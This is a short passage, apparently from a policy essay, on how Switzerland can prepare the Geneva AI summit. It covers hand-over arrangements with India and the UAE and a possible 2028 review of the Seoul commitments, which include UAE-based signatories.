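The Road to Geneva is the clearest reform so far. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) announces one of its approved events, a conference near Lausanne on 10 November about countries that depend on American and Chinese AI. Rösti gave his Bern speech at another. Both events are in Switzerland, which limits their use to an official in Nairobi. Outside the official programme, Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) promised regular online calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

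Switzerland can't create a permanent secretariat or a core group alone, because other governments would have to join and probably pay. But it can explain its invitations without anyone's permission, and as of early October 2026 it had more than eight months left to do so. It could also invite India and the UAE to sign a short agreement on what each host must hand to the next, which would formalize their informal troika at almost no cost.

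The choice of the UAE meets the memo's request for about two years' notice. It also makes the rules agreed in Geneva more important, because two of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are based in the UAE. A review of those commitments in 2028 would require the UAE, as host, to question organisations from its own country. None of the twenty is based in Switzerland, so the Swiss could propose the rules for such a review in 2027 with much less embarrassment.
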